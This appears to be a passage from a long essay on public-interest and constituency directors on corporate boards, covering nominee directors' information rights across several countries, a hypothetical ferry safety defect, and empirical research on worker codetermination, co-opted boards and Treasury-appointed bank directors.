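A hostile board could restrict a public director's access to information in three ways. It could ask the director to agree to limits before joining, or move sensitive work to a committee. If the director threatened to go to a regulator, the company could argue that they were now adversaries and cut off legal advice when the director most needed it.

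German supervisory directors depend more than Delaware directors on what managers send them. FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains that managers must report on some subjects regularly and on others when asked, and that every supervisory director may read the reports. One director can request a report, but it goes to the whole board. Only the whole board can decide to inspect the books or send in an expert. A state nominee acting alone therefore cannot go through the company's files, whereas a Delaware director usually can.

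### The Second Bank's government directors

In 1833, the directors of the Second Bank of the United States used committees to limit the role of its government directors. President Jackson set out the complaint in a paper he read to his cabinet that September. At the start of the year, none of the five directors he had appointed sat on any committee. The Bank later put some of them on committees, but not on the exchange committee, a small group that made many of the largest loans. When the government directors asked the full board to take back this business, the majority refused and changed the rules to match the practice.

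Jackson directed them to report to him, and they did in April and August 1833. They told him that the board had let the Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, spend whatever he liked on publicity. The Bank spent about $80,000 on this in 1831 and 1832, partly for newspapers, reprinted speeches and attacks on Jackson's veto of a new charter for the Bank. Biddle had produced no receipts for much of the money. The government directors proposed that the Bank account for it in detail, but the majority voted them down, declared its confidence in Biddle and asked him to carry on.

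Jackson already hated the Bank, so the reports probably gave him better arguments for moving the government's deposits rather than changing his mind. The Spectator reported in January 1834 that the Bank's directors attributed the attacks on it to their refusal to consult the new administration's political views.

Jackson's opponents controlled the Senate, which had to confirm the government directors each year. On February 27, 1834, it rejected one of them, Henry Gilpin, by 24 votes to 20, according to Voteview's *23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 11*. It also rejected the other three who had reported. Jackson nominated the same four men again in March, with a long defense of what they had done. He argued that they were public officers, not ordinary directors, because the government would keep its five seats even if it sold all its shares. He also pointed out that the President could go to court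 to have the Bank's charter revoked, and that the Treasury could move its deposits. He called the government directors "watchful sentinels" because both powers depended on someone reporting abuses, and the directors who committed them were unlikely to do so.

That is a good argument, but Jackson had to infer the duty to report from the charter as a whole. Congress was much clearer about this duty three decades later, when it provided for government directors at the Union Pacific. Jackson also noticed that the dispute had put government directors in an unpleasant position, since he would dismiss any who did not report to him and the Senate would apparently reject any who did.

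The Senate rejected the four again. It also censured Jackson on March 28, after he refused to hand over a document it demanded (United States Senate, *Senate Censures President*). Jackson then chose other people, and in May the Senate approved three of them by 42 votes to none (Voteview, *23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 71*).

A Senate committee under John Tyler, a future president, then investigated the Bank. Tyler reported in December 1834 that the exchange committee dated from 1817, that the government directors of the time had voted for it, and that any director could read its records. He found no concealment. But the full board saw the exchange committee's loans only after they were made, so a government director could learn of a bad loan too late to stop it. In his *Special Message* the following month, Jackson complained that the Bank had let Tyler's committee see books that it had refused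 to show the government directors.

The government directors responded to the Bank's publicity spending about as well as a small minority can. They found the facts, tried to fix the problem within the board and then told someone who had the power to act. But they reported to a president who was the Bank's main enemy, and the Senate treated them as his agents. If they had reported to someone more neutral, their reports might have been more credible and they might have found it easier to keep their seats.

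### What a nominee may pass on

A modern nominee who sent a minister the same sort of report would need legal permission. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who represents it on the board. Kalisman had promised not to share privileged documents with OTK, so Laster did not have to apply this rule. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) notes that the rule seems to conflict with a 1993 Delaware decision.

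*Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024) drew the limits more clearly. Companies controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4 percent of Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing equipment, and were angry about its $8 billion purchase of a cancer-testing firm. In May 2023 shareholders elected one of Icahn's employees, Andrew Teno, to Illumina's board. Teno gave Icahn confidential papers, including legal advice, and Icahn's companies used them to sue the other directors. Teno said nobody objected when he mentioned at a board dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff."

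The judge removed the confidential material from the lawsuit. Earlier cases had let directors share information with a shareholder in two situations. In the first, the shareholder had a right to choose the director, through a contract or its voting power. In the second, the director also controlled the shareholder or owed it a fiduciary duty, and could not be expected to forget in one role what he had learned in the other. Neither applied to Teno, who was only an employee whom Icahn's companies had nominated, and he had agreed to a code of conduct that forbade sharing.

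A ministry that gets a board seat under a rescue contract and holds shares would probably qualify, as long as the nominee had not promised secrecy. A public director at a company in which the government owns no shares would fit neither situation, because the director would not be sharing information with a shareholder. Fioravanti did not rule out other exceptions, but a director would be unwise to rely on one that no court has recognized. Congress could settle the matter by statute, and one AI bill has clauses on directors' duties and immunity.

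Delaware also limits what shareholders may do with board information they receive. They cannot pass it on freely, and the law treats them as insiders who must not trade on it. Fioravanti thought that most activist investors would therefore prefer not to receive it. A ministry that hopes to sell its shares soon has the same reason to limit what it asks its nominee.

British law gives nominees no general right to report to whoever appointed them. They need the company's consent, which is often given in a shareholders' agreement or the company's articles. In New Zealand, section 145 of the *Companies Act 1993* lets directors disclose information to a person whose interests they represent unless the board forbids it, and the recipient's name goes into a company register. The register is a good idea because it lets the other directors see where information has gone. But a majority of the board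 can vote to stop the reports, as the Second Bank's majority surely would have.

In Germany, section 394 of the Stock Corporation Act exempts supervisory directors whom a federal, state or local authority has put on the board from the duty of secrecy when they make reports they owe that authority. The duty to report must come from a law, the company's charter or an agreement of which the supervisory board has received written notice. A civil servant's ordinary duty to obey superiors is not enough, according to the law firm SZA, and a nominee who reports without a proper basis may have to pay damages or face prosecution. Nominees must leave out company secrets that are irrelevant to the report's purpose.

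Section 395 extends the duty of secrecy to the officials who receive the reports to manage or audit the authority's shareholding. They may discuss the contents with other officials in the course of their work, but auditors who publish their findings must leave out the company's secrets.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in September 2024 on how widely these reports can be shared. Diroll (2025), in *Kommunalrecht*, reproduces the decision. A mayor sat on the supervisory board of a company in which his city indirectly held shares. Political groups on the city council asked for papers connected with a 2018 board meeting, and he refused because of his duty of secrecy. Only one letter was still in dispute when the case reached the court, which ruled for the groups. State law required the city's representatives to tell the council about important matters early, and section 394 did not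 require a special guarantee that the council would keep the information secret.

Some legal scholars had argued for such a guarantee because a secret is more likely to leak when a whole council knows it. The court gave more weight to democratic control, because voters elect the council to oversee the city's businesses and it can't do that without information. Another 2006 paper from the Deutscher Bundestag concluded that the national government must pass on to parliament what it learns from these reports where parliament needs it for effective oversight.

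The German rule is the best of these models for a public director who has to report to government. It specifies in advance who may receive a report, and a board majority cannot cancel a duty imposed by statute. But lawmakers designed it for companies in which the state has a stake, so it would need rewriting for companies in which the state has none.

### Directors who guard military secrets

Some American companies that the government does not own already have directors who answer partly to a government agency. When a foreign company buys an American firm that does classified work, the firm can lose its security clearance unless it keeps classified information from its new parent. The Defense Department usually handles this through an agreement with the firm and the parent.

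Under a special security agreement, which BAE Systems' American subsidiary has, the parent can put its own representatives, called inside directors, on the board. The firm must also have a larger number of outside directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the parent. The parent proposes them, but the Defense Department has to approve them. The outside directors and executives who hold clearances form a security committee that oversees the classified work. The outside directors also control visits and monitor communications between the firm and its parent.

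A proxy agreement goes further. The parent hands its votes to American proxy holders, usually three, whom the department has also approved. They sit on the board and run the firm almost as if they owned it. The parent keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business, merging it or filing for bankruptcy.

| Who | Ordinary business information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
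| Inside director | Yes | No |
| Outside director | Yes | Yes, where the work requires it |
| Proxy holder | Yes | Yes, where the work requires it |
| Parent under a special security agreement | Yes, through its inside directors | No |
| Parent under a proxy agreement | Limited, mostly financial reports | No |

Outside directors and proxy holders still owe duties to the firm, but they also promise the government in writing to enforce the agreement. The firm reports to the department every year, and the outside directors and proxy holders must make sure that violations are reported too. An outside director who reports a violation is not disloyal to the firm, because the firm signed the agreement that requires the report.

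These directors have three advantages that most public directors lack: a narrow job, a clear place to report problems, and the backing of an agency that can revoke the firm's clearance and so end much of its business. Their performance is hard to judge, though, because neither the firm nor the department is keen to publicize a breach of military secrets. They also protect the government's secrets from the parent company, whereas a public director would more often have to tell the government the company's own secrets, which managers have more reason to resist.

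### A safety defect at Calder Ferries

Suppose Calder Ferries, the invented company from earlier, is listed on a stock exchange, and the finance ministry holds some of its shares as well as its rescue loan. The ministry's official on the board reads in an unpublished engineering report that the bow doors on Calder's newest ship could fail in heavy seas. Managers want a second opinion, which will take a month, and plan to keep the ship sailing until then.

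In every country the official can tell the other directors and the company's lawyers straight away. The official should ask the board to take the ship out of service and to record the request in the minutes. The former harbor master and the retired judge, who hold the public-interest seats, can join the request. The islands' council may hear nothing, because its observer may have to leave before the discussion starts.

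The rules on telling the ministry differ.

| Law | May the official tell the ministry? | What may the ministry do with the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Probably, because a contract gives the ministry the seat, unless the official has promised secrecy | Use it to watch over its investment, but not pass it on freely or trade on it |
| Britain | Only if Calder consents, perhaps through the rescue contract | Whatever the consent allows |
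| Germany | Yes, if the official has a valid duty to report and the defect is relevant to it | Share it with officials who manage or audit the shareholding, who must keep it secret |
| New Zealand | Yes, unless the board forbids it | Section 145 does not say, but the ministry would probably have to keep it confidential |

The finance ministry can't order a ship to stay in port, but the maritime safety regulator can, and the simplest way to inform the regulator is to have Calder report the problem. In the United States, a ship's owner must notify the Coast Guard immediately of a hazardous condition on board. Calder's managers might reply that they want the second opinion because they don't yet know whether the doors are dangerous. A duty to report known dangers gives managers a reason to delay finding out, and a director who has read the engineers' warning is well placed to object to the delay.

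If Calder still refuses to report, the official may have to go to the regulator alone. A 2019 European Union directive protects non-executive directors who report breaches of transport safety law to the authorities. It also protects directors who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. New Zealand's whistleblower law covers board members who report a serious risk to public safety. British courts recognize a public-interest defense. In the 1980s they let a newspaper publish leaked documents suggesting that a police breath-testing machine was unreliable.

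American directors have patchier protection. A federal statute shields people from trade-secret claims if they tell an official in confidence about a suspected violation of law, but it does not stop the company from suing for breach of fiduciary duty. Such a suit would probably fail if the company was breaking the law, since directors must not allow that, but it would have a better chance if the suspicion was mistaken.

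Insider-trading law applies from the moment the official reads the report, because news of the defect would probably lower Calder's share price. Neither the official nor a ministry that has heard about the defect can sell Calder shares until the company discloses it publicly. In the European Union and Britain, even passing on the information is unlawful unless doing so is a normal part of the person's job. In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Danish director, elected by employees, who had told the head of a union about a planned merger. It held that such a disclosure must be strictly necessary for the director's duties. The official should therefore tell only the few people at the ministry who need to know.

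European and British rules also require a listed company to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible. The company may wait if it has a legitimate reason, the delay does not mislead the public and the information stays secret. American companies can often wait until their next regular report. Once Calder publishes, the official can discuss whatever has become public.

A journalist might file an open-records request with the ministry. American agencies can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private, though they normally ask the company for its views before deciding. Britain exempts information that an authority received in confidence. A separate British exemption for commercial interests applies unless the public interest in release is stronger. German freedom-of-information law generally does not override secrecy duties in other statutes, such as the one in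 section 395.

Calder's lawyers may advise the official to read the report only on the company's system, so that the ministry never holds a copy. That would protect the company's secrets but leave the ministry with no record of what its official knew. If the doors later failed, ministers could say they had not been told.

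## Worker directors and what codetermination changed

The deckhand whom the workforce elected to the board of Calder Ferries is a constituency director. Economists know much more about directors of this kind than about public directors, because many European countries have codetermination, a legal right of workers to elect some of a company's directors. The right usually applies once a company reaches a threshold number of employees, which ranges from 25 in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg, according to worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation*. Researchers can therefore compare companies just above and just below a threshold, which nobody has been able to do for the public seats at FINRA or Fannie Mae.

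### Half the seats in Germany

German workers' share of the supervisory board depends on the company's size and industry. The table is based on the largest board each law normally produces, and on the assumption that everyone attends and the worker directors vote together.

| Company | Workers' seats | Other votes they need to win |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 employees | 7 of 21 | 4 |
| More than 2,000 employees | 10 of 20 | 1 |
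| Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees | 10 of 21 | 1, which a neutral member can supply |

Germany's 1951 law for coal and steel companies is the only one that gives workers full parity. Workers and shareholders each have ten seats, and one more goes to a neutral member acceptable to both sides. Under the 1976 law for other large companies, the chair gets a second vote if a motion ties twice, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides don't agree on one.

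Suppose the managers of a company with a 20-seat board want to close a factory. All ten worker directors vote against the plan and all ten shareholder directors vote for it. The board votes again and ties again, so the chair casts a second vote and the plan passes 11 to 10. A representative of the managerial staff holds one of the ten worker seats. If that director sides with management, the plan passes 11 to 9 without the chair's second vote.

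The workers' votes become valuable when shareholder directors disagree. If each shareholder director independently backed the closure with probability 0.9, all ten would back it only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the workers would save the factory the other 65 percent. In practice, the shareholder directors know that a single defector can lose them the vote, and the two sides often meet separately beforehand, so this calculation overstates the workers' chances. But some shareholder directors have different aims from the rest. At Commerzbank, for instance, the state's two nominees could have joined the workers and outvoted everyone else by 12 to 8.

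### What happened to wages, investment and jobs

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would be ruinous. Workers would use their board seats to take more of the company's income, investors would expect this and invest less, and wages would eventually fall.

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) tested the prediction using a political compromise. Until 1994, almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the board. The government wanted to exempt companies with up to 500 employees, the opposition objected, and they settled on exempting only new ones. A small company registered on August 9, 1994 generally still has worker directors, while one registered a day later has none. The researchers compared companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the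 two years after. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The main estimates ruled out a rise of more than about 4 percent in what a company pays comparable workers, whereas American unions are associated with wages 10 to 20 percent higher. Profits and the rate at which workers left didn't change noticeably either. Investment seems to have gone up, although Jensen and Meckling had expected it to collapse. Companies with worker directors had roughly 55 to 80 percent more fixed assets per worker, but that estimate is so imprecise that the real difference could be small.

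*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that Norwegian workers who moved to a company with worker directors ended up earning about 4 percent more than former colleagues who moved to one without. Their pay was also safer. A 10 percent fall in a company's value added reduced wages by 0.2 percent if it had worker directors and by 0.9 percent if it didn't. But companies with worker directors also tended to be larger and more unionized, and both advantages disappeared once the researchers accounted for size and unionization.

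Norwegian workers can demand a director once their company has 30 employees. Wages do not jump at that size, but this is weak evidence that worker directors have no effect on pay, because the share of workers with a representative on the board rises by only about nine percentage points at the cutoff. Even a 10 percent raise for the workers affected would lift average wages by 0.9 percent, which could easily go undetected. The stronger evidence is that wages stayed flat in the years after companies took on their first worker directors.

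The Finnish results are the most encouraging. A 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation but let each company negotiate the form. If the two sides couldn't agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a body of the company's choosing. Many representatives joined management teams, where they could speak but almost never vote. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had been above and below 150 employees in 1988. Output per worker rose by about 7 percent and profit margins didn't change. Wages rose slightly at most. The share of workers who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14 percent. Finland was then in a severe recession, so the effect on layoffs may be smaller in normal times.

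France is a useful test because its unions and employers get on badly. In 2015 it began requiring worker directors at private companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country, down from 5,000. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found little effect on wages and no harm to profits or investment. At companies above the new cutoff, the share of temporary contracts fell by one to two percentage points from about five percent. Fewer workers also seemed to leave, but most of those estimates could be due to chance.

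*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) found no effect of codetermination reforms on national economies or on relations between workers and employers, but national figures are too noisy to show a modest effect.

### The studies that found lower share prices

In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid compared large listed German companies in which workers held half the board seats with others in which workers held a third. Investors valued the first group 31 percent lower. Gorton and Schmid concluded that worker directors had steered these companies away from shareholder value and toward a larger payroll.

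Gorton and Schmid looked at the step from a third of the seats to half, while Jäger and colleagues' study of the 1994 reform looked at the step from none to a third, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. The companies in the later study were mostly small and unlisted, so it couldn't examine share prices, and it also had no data on dividends. Worker directors could do no harm with a third of the seats and still cost shareholders money with half.

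But the 31 percent figure is probably too high. A company gets parity by having more than 2,000 employees, and companies with many employees differ from leaner ones in ways that investors care about. A company that cuts jobs may also drop below the cutoff just as its prospects change. A company's registration date in 1994 has no such connection with its later size. A lower share price also isn't necessarily a loss to society, since some of the value shareholders lost may have gone to workers.

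In *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018), E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that German companies with equal numbers of worker and shareholder directors protected their skilled workers from layoffs when their industry hit trouble. Those workers earned about 3.3 percent less in return, and shareholders were no worse off. Unskilled workers got no protection, which suggests that worker directors look after some of their voters better than others.

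### Why the effects are small

In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for these modest results. Worker directors are nearly always in the minority. Many European workplaces already consult their workers informally. And unions, industry-wide wage agreements and labor law may already deal with the problems that worker directors could otherwise solve. Critics on the left would add that worker directors come to adopt the company's point of view.

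The minority explanation has the most support. If votes matter, effects should grow with workers' share of the seats, and they seem to. In Germany, giving workers a third of the seats did not raise wages, while giving them half apparently protected skilled workers' jobs. An older study by Jan Svejnar found that full parity in coal and steel raised wages by about 6 percent, although it compared whole industries in the unusual conditions of the 1950s.

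Finland is an exception to this pattern. Its worker representatives achieved something with hardly any votes, probably because information is enough when both sides can gain. A manager may welcome workers' advice on how to avoid a bad layoff, for example, but shareholders will use their majority to stop money being moved from them to workers. A public director would likewise find it easier to get a board to act on dangers that also threaten the company than on harms that it profits from.

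The evidence doesn't support the idea that existing consultation left worker directors with little to do. Most large German workplaces have a works council, an elected body that must agree to decisions on matters such as working hours. If works councils had made worker directors redundant, the directors should have had more effect in industries where councils are rare. Jäger and colleagues found that, if anything, they had less effect there. Results were similar in France, where labour relations are poor, which also counts against the idea that good relations hide the effect, though large French companies have works councils and unions too. The best test would be a country with worker directors and very little other worker representation, but no such country exists.

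It is harder to tell whether worker directors adopt the company's view. German supervisory boards often vote unanimously, which could mean that worker directors have given in or that both sides settled their differences before the meeting. The Finnish researchers surveyed 111 worker representatives. Most wanted to prevent layoffs and improve working conditions, but fewer than 5 percent thought they could influence strategic decisions such as outsourcing or investment. Only a fifth of those invited replied, and people seldom say they have adopted the company's view. Still, the answers suggest that worker representatives are held back more by limited power than by unwillingness to push for workers' interests.

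In France, worker directors' problems may start with their limited access to board committees. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) documented this limited access and found that the 2013 law that first required worker directors in large private companies had no significant effect on performance.

### British Steel, the Post Office and Volkswagen

Britain tried worker directors twice in state-owned companies, under different rules. In 1968 the British Steel Corporation put workers on the boards of its regional groups. It chose them from names the unions suggested and at first made them give up any union office. The group boards mainly advised managers, who made the important decisions elsewhere. *The Worker Directors* (1976), a study of the scheme by Peter Brannen and colleagues, found that the directors had little influence, tended to accept management's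 view of the business, and had lost touch with the workers they were supposed to represent. The company later let them keep their union posts.

The Post Office's experiment, which began in 1978, was much bolder. Unions nominated seven members of its main board, the same number as came from management. Five independent members, two of them representing consumers, held the balance of power. The union directors kept their ties to the unions and were more willing to challenge managers. But Eric Batstone, Anthony Ferner and Michael Terry concluded in *Unions on the Board* (1983) that they too changed little, partly because managers kept contentious business away from the board. Managers disliked the arrangement, and a new Conservative government let it lapse after two years.

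The British Steel directors became detached from the workforce, while the Post Office directors stayed loyal to it and were bypassed by managers. Both schemes were short and took place in declining or troubled state industries, so they can't show how a settled system would work. They do suggest that fixing one of these problems may cause the other.

Volkswagen managers paid worker representatives for their cooperation. Workers have unusual power at the company because they hold half of the 20 supervisory board seats, and two more belong to the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder that also cares about local jobs. From the mid-1990s, Peter Hartz, the personnel executive, arranged almost €2 million in secret bonuses for Klaus Volkert, who led the works council and sat on the supervisory board. The company also paid for sex workers and luxury trips for works council members, and paid Volkert's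 girlfriend in Brazil for work she hadn't done. The scandal broke in 2005. Hartz confessed and received a suspended sentence and a fine. In 2008, a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison.

The payments show that managers thought Volkert's goodwill was worth a lot, which is hard to reconcile with the view that worker directors never matter. They also show that elections are poor protection against bribes that voters don't know about. German unions expect their members on supervisory boards to give most of their directors' fees to a foundation, a sensible rule that public directors could copy. That rule would not have stopped Hartz, who paid Volkert through the company's ordinary payroll and expense accounts.

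### What the public lacks

Thousands of worker directors have read confidential papers and sat through difficult meetings, and the better studies find no fall in investment or profits. This is the most useful result for supporters of public directors, because opponents worry that outsiders will damage candor and business judgment. But worker directors usually want the company to grow, because growth protects jobs. A public director might want it to delay a product or leave a market, so the findings on investment may not apply to public directors.

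Worker directors also have an electorate small enough to notice what they do. If Calder's deckhand votes to cut crews, the crews will hear of it and can choose someone else. Nobody can organize an election among everyone who might one day ride a ferry, so a public director answers in practice to whoever appoints them.

Worker directors also know the business from the inside. The deckhand may have heard about the bow doors from a mechanic months before the engineers wrote their report. German worker directors usually sit on the works council as well, which gives them a second source of information that doesn't depend on the executives. A retired judge who joins the board knows only what is in the board papers, unless the seat comes with staff or something like the employee hotline Christopher Stone proposed.

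The union also trains worker directors, lends them experts and can make trouble for a company that ignores them. The nearest equivalent for a public director is a regulator that will act on a warning, as the Defense Department can when an outside director reports a leak of secrets. Without such a regulator, a public director who loses a vote has no outside body to appeal to.

Worker directors can't simply stand in for the public. Workers share the public's interest in fixing dangers they also face, such as faulty doors on a ship they crew. But if the ship's fumes were making islanders ill and the remedy was to retire the ship and its crew, the crew would probably side with the managers. Worker representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. No evidence shows that these directors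 knew, but the employees who elected them depended on those sales for their jobs.

In June 2026 an advisory body to the French government concluded that economic efficiency alone could not justify stronger worker representation on boards and recommended treating it as a question of democracy as well, according to *Worker participation and social democracy in France* (2026). That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it justifies having worker directors even if they change very little, because the people affected have chosen someone to speak for them. The argument is harder to make for public directors because the public hasn't voted for them.

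## Whether outside directors are won over by management

The worker directors at British Steel drifted toward management's view of the business, even though they came from the workforce. Public directors may be even easier to win over, because they have no electorate to notice such a change. Co-optation occurs when a director meant to check management comes to share its outlook or depend on its favor. It can happen in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

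| Route | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Managers help choose agreeable people | Directors who joined under the chief executive are softer from the start than those who joined earlier |
| Information | Directors know only what managers tell them | The same directors object more once they have their own staff or sources |
| Social pressure | Directors come to like their colleagues and dislike being difficult | Objections fade the longer a director serves |
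| Hope of reward | Directors want another term or later work | Directors object more in their final term, or those who object get fewer jobs afterwards |

Government appointment removes only one of the ways a director can come to side with management. When the transport minister picks the former harbor master for the board of Calder Ferries, the chief executive cannot choose someone agreeable for that seat. But the harbor master still reads papers that the chief executive's staff wrote, eats dinner with the other directors and may hope for a second term.

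Management's influence over outside directors is easiest to study when it comes through selection, because companies publish the dates directors join. Friendships are harder to see, and *External Networking*, a study of directors' connections to chief executives, suggests that legal tests of independence may miss them. That could be one reason researchers have struggled to show that independent boards improve performance.

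### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen proposed measuring selection by the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. They call this share co-option. It is 0 if every director was there first and 1 if none was.

Suppose Calder's chief executive was already a director when he got the job four years ago. Since then, four of the nine directors have joined: one of the independents, the retired judge, the deckhand and the harbor master. Co-option is therefore 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. The average was 0.47 in Coles and colleagues' sample of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010.

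The measure treats a director's arrival date as a sign of the chief executive's influence. That is reasonable at most American companies, where the chief executive at least approves the list of candidates, but misleading at Calder, where the workforce elected the deckhand and the minister appointed the harbor master. If we count only the directors whom the chief executive could have helped to choose, the figure falls to 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. This count still includes the judge because the board filled that seat, even though it exists for the public.

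Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two-thirds weaker at a company where 79 percent of directors were co-opted than at one with the average of 47 percent. The same difference was associated with 7 percent more pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, without a stronger link between pay and performance. It was also associated with about 3 percent more capital spending. The dismissal result is rough because companies often describe a dismissal as a retirement, and the researchers counted anyone who left before the age of 60 as dismissed.

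The share of directors who passed the usual test of independence explained little of the difference in chief executives' dismissals or pay. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive seemed to be weak monitors. When more independent directors had joined before the chief executive, the chief executive earned less and was more likely to be dismissed after a bad year. A director's ties to the company seem to matter less for checking managers than whether the current chief executive was involved in the appointment.

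These results don't separate selection from social pressure. Coles and colleagues also weighted each director by years of service, which should strengthen the pattern if chief executives win directors over gradually. The results were similar, but the two measures are so closely correlated that the results could hardly have differed much.

### Captured boards or successful executives

The chief executive's success could instead explain all of this. One who has done well for ten years will have seen many directors arrive, will earn a lot and will probably survive a bad year. In some economic models, able executives bargain for less supervision, and the board is right to agree because it has already learned that they are able.

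Coles and colleagues tested in two ways the effects of co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. They first removed the part of co-option that the chief executive's length of service could explain, and the results were largely unchanged. They then used a 2002 rule change, in which the main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new ones, all of whom arrived after the sitting chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's success. In this second test, the effect on pay remained clear, the effect on dismissal became less certain, and the effect on investment was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

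That is decent evidence that co-option itself matters, at least for pay. But other corporate reforms took effect at the same time, so the researchers had to estimate their impact from companies that already had independent majorities, then subtract it.

*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) covers a much longer period, using records of more than 16,000 chief executives from 1918 to 2011. Some of its findings support the objection. Boards became less independent as a chief executive's tenure lengthened, most steeply after good results. But the decline was so slow that, at the average rate, a ten-member board would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with one who had ties to the company.

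Graham and colleagues' most useful test compared how share prices moved after chief executives died in office. Prices did about 3 percent better after the deaths of powerful chief executives than after the deaths of others. Graham and colleagues defined power as long service, also chairing the board or having founded the company, so the test does not directly measure co-option. A founder's death may also make a profitable sale of the company more likely. Still, the result is hard to explain if these boards had simply learned to trust a talented leader, because investors should then have been especially sorry to lose that person.

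A chief executive's sudden death is also a useful test of co-option, because every surviving director joined the board before the successor took over, so measured co-option resets to zero. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (Ghafoor, 2024) used such deaths to support its finding that companies with more co-opted boards hold more cash and get less value from it.

Co-option may also have benefits. Hasan and Miah (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. Some linked co-option to misconduct and manipulated earnings, while others linked it to more spending on research. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found more innovation at companies with more co-opted directors, particularly co-opted independent ones, and suggested that managers take more risks when they feel safe in their jobs. This is a better argument for co-option from the shareholders' point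 of view than from the public's, because letting a talented executive take risks may make shareholders richer while people outside the company bear part of the risk.

### Treasury directors at rescued banks

Almost none of this research is about government-appointed directors. The closest study is of the American bank rescue that began in 2008. The Treasury put about $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred shares that paid a fixed dividend every quarter. It could send an observer to a bank's board meetings after five missed dividends and appoint up to two voting directors after six. The bank paid these directors, and they had the usual duties of a director.

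Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024) found in *The carrot and the stick* that many of the banks responded by stopping just short of a sixth missed payment. Across all banks and quarters, cases of five missed payments were only 3.4 percent rarer than cases of four, but cases of six were 24 percent rarer than cases of five.

An earlier version of the paper by Mücke and colleagues gives the average change in a bank's total of missed payments from one quarter to the next. The total rose by almost 0.8 at banks that had missed one, two or three payments. It rose by 0.64 at banks that had missed four, which risked an observer if they missed another. At five missed payments it rose by only 0.42, and at six, when the threat of a director had already come true, by 0.77. Managers apparently disliked the prospect of a director more than that of an observer, although those at some banks with four missed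 payments may already have been worrying about the sixth.

In 2013 the Treasury announced that it had stopped appointing directors. Pezone (2023) reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments then reduced their capital. The threat of appointed directors had evidently affected how these banks were run.

Managers who expected to win over the Treasury's directors would have had little reason to avoid them. So the bunching at five payments is evidence against easy co-optation, but it doesn't show that the directors were effective, since managers may have feared clumsy officials as much as vigilant ones.

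The effects of actual appointments are more informative on this question. Of 162 banks that became eligible, 16 received at least one Treasury director. Compared with similar rescued banks, those 16 became more profitable and had a smaller share of bad loans. They also became less likely to manipulate their reported earnings. The chief executive's pay fell. In the earlier version of the paper, it fell only at banks that were performing poorly, where a vigilant director would want to cut it.

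Sixteen banks is a small sample, and the Treasury did not choose them at random. It gave priority to banks in which it had invested more than $25 million, and it may have favored those it thought a director could help. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which makes the comparison more credible, but the Treasury could have known things about these banks that are not in the data. Pezone acknowledges that the study cannot establish cause and effect.

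The study is also better evidence about independence from managers than about service to the public, because the Treasury and the other shareholders both wanted healthy banks that could pay dividends.

Citigroup is a more dramatic example but weaker evidence. In 2009 it agreed to a board with an independent majority when the Treasury converted part of its investment into ordinary shares. Six new directors joined, three of whom had worked in government or bank supervision. One of the other three, Michael O'Neill, became chairman and forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, in October 2012. But O'Neill was a former bank chief executive who had once been a contender for Pandit's job, so he may not have needed the government's encouragement.

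### State officials on pension boards

A director can resist managers and still serve someone other than the public. The boards of trustees of American public pension funds include government officials, members of the pension plan and people from the general public. In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) compared 13,559 private equity investments that 212 of these pension funds made between 1990 and 2011. Private equity here includes investment funds that buy companies, back start-ups or develop property.

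Boards with more state officials earned lower returns. On a ten-member board, having one more official who was appointed by another official was associated with annual returns about 0.9 percentage points lower. The difference was about 0.5 points for an official who held the seat because of their job, such as a state treasurer. One more trustee elected by plan members was associated with returns 0.2 to 0.4 points lower.

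Inexperience explained most of the shortfall for elected plan members but not for the officials, who knew a fair amount about finance. Andonov and colleagues found that boards with more officials put extra money into funds based in their own state and chose smaller funds with less experienced managers. Returns were lower where the finance industry had given more to the campaigns of politicians on the board. At a pension fund with $10 billion, an extra $100,000 in contributions was associated with annual returns 0.24 percentage points lower.

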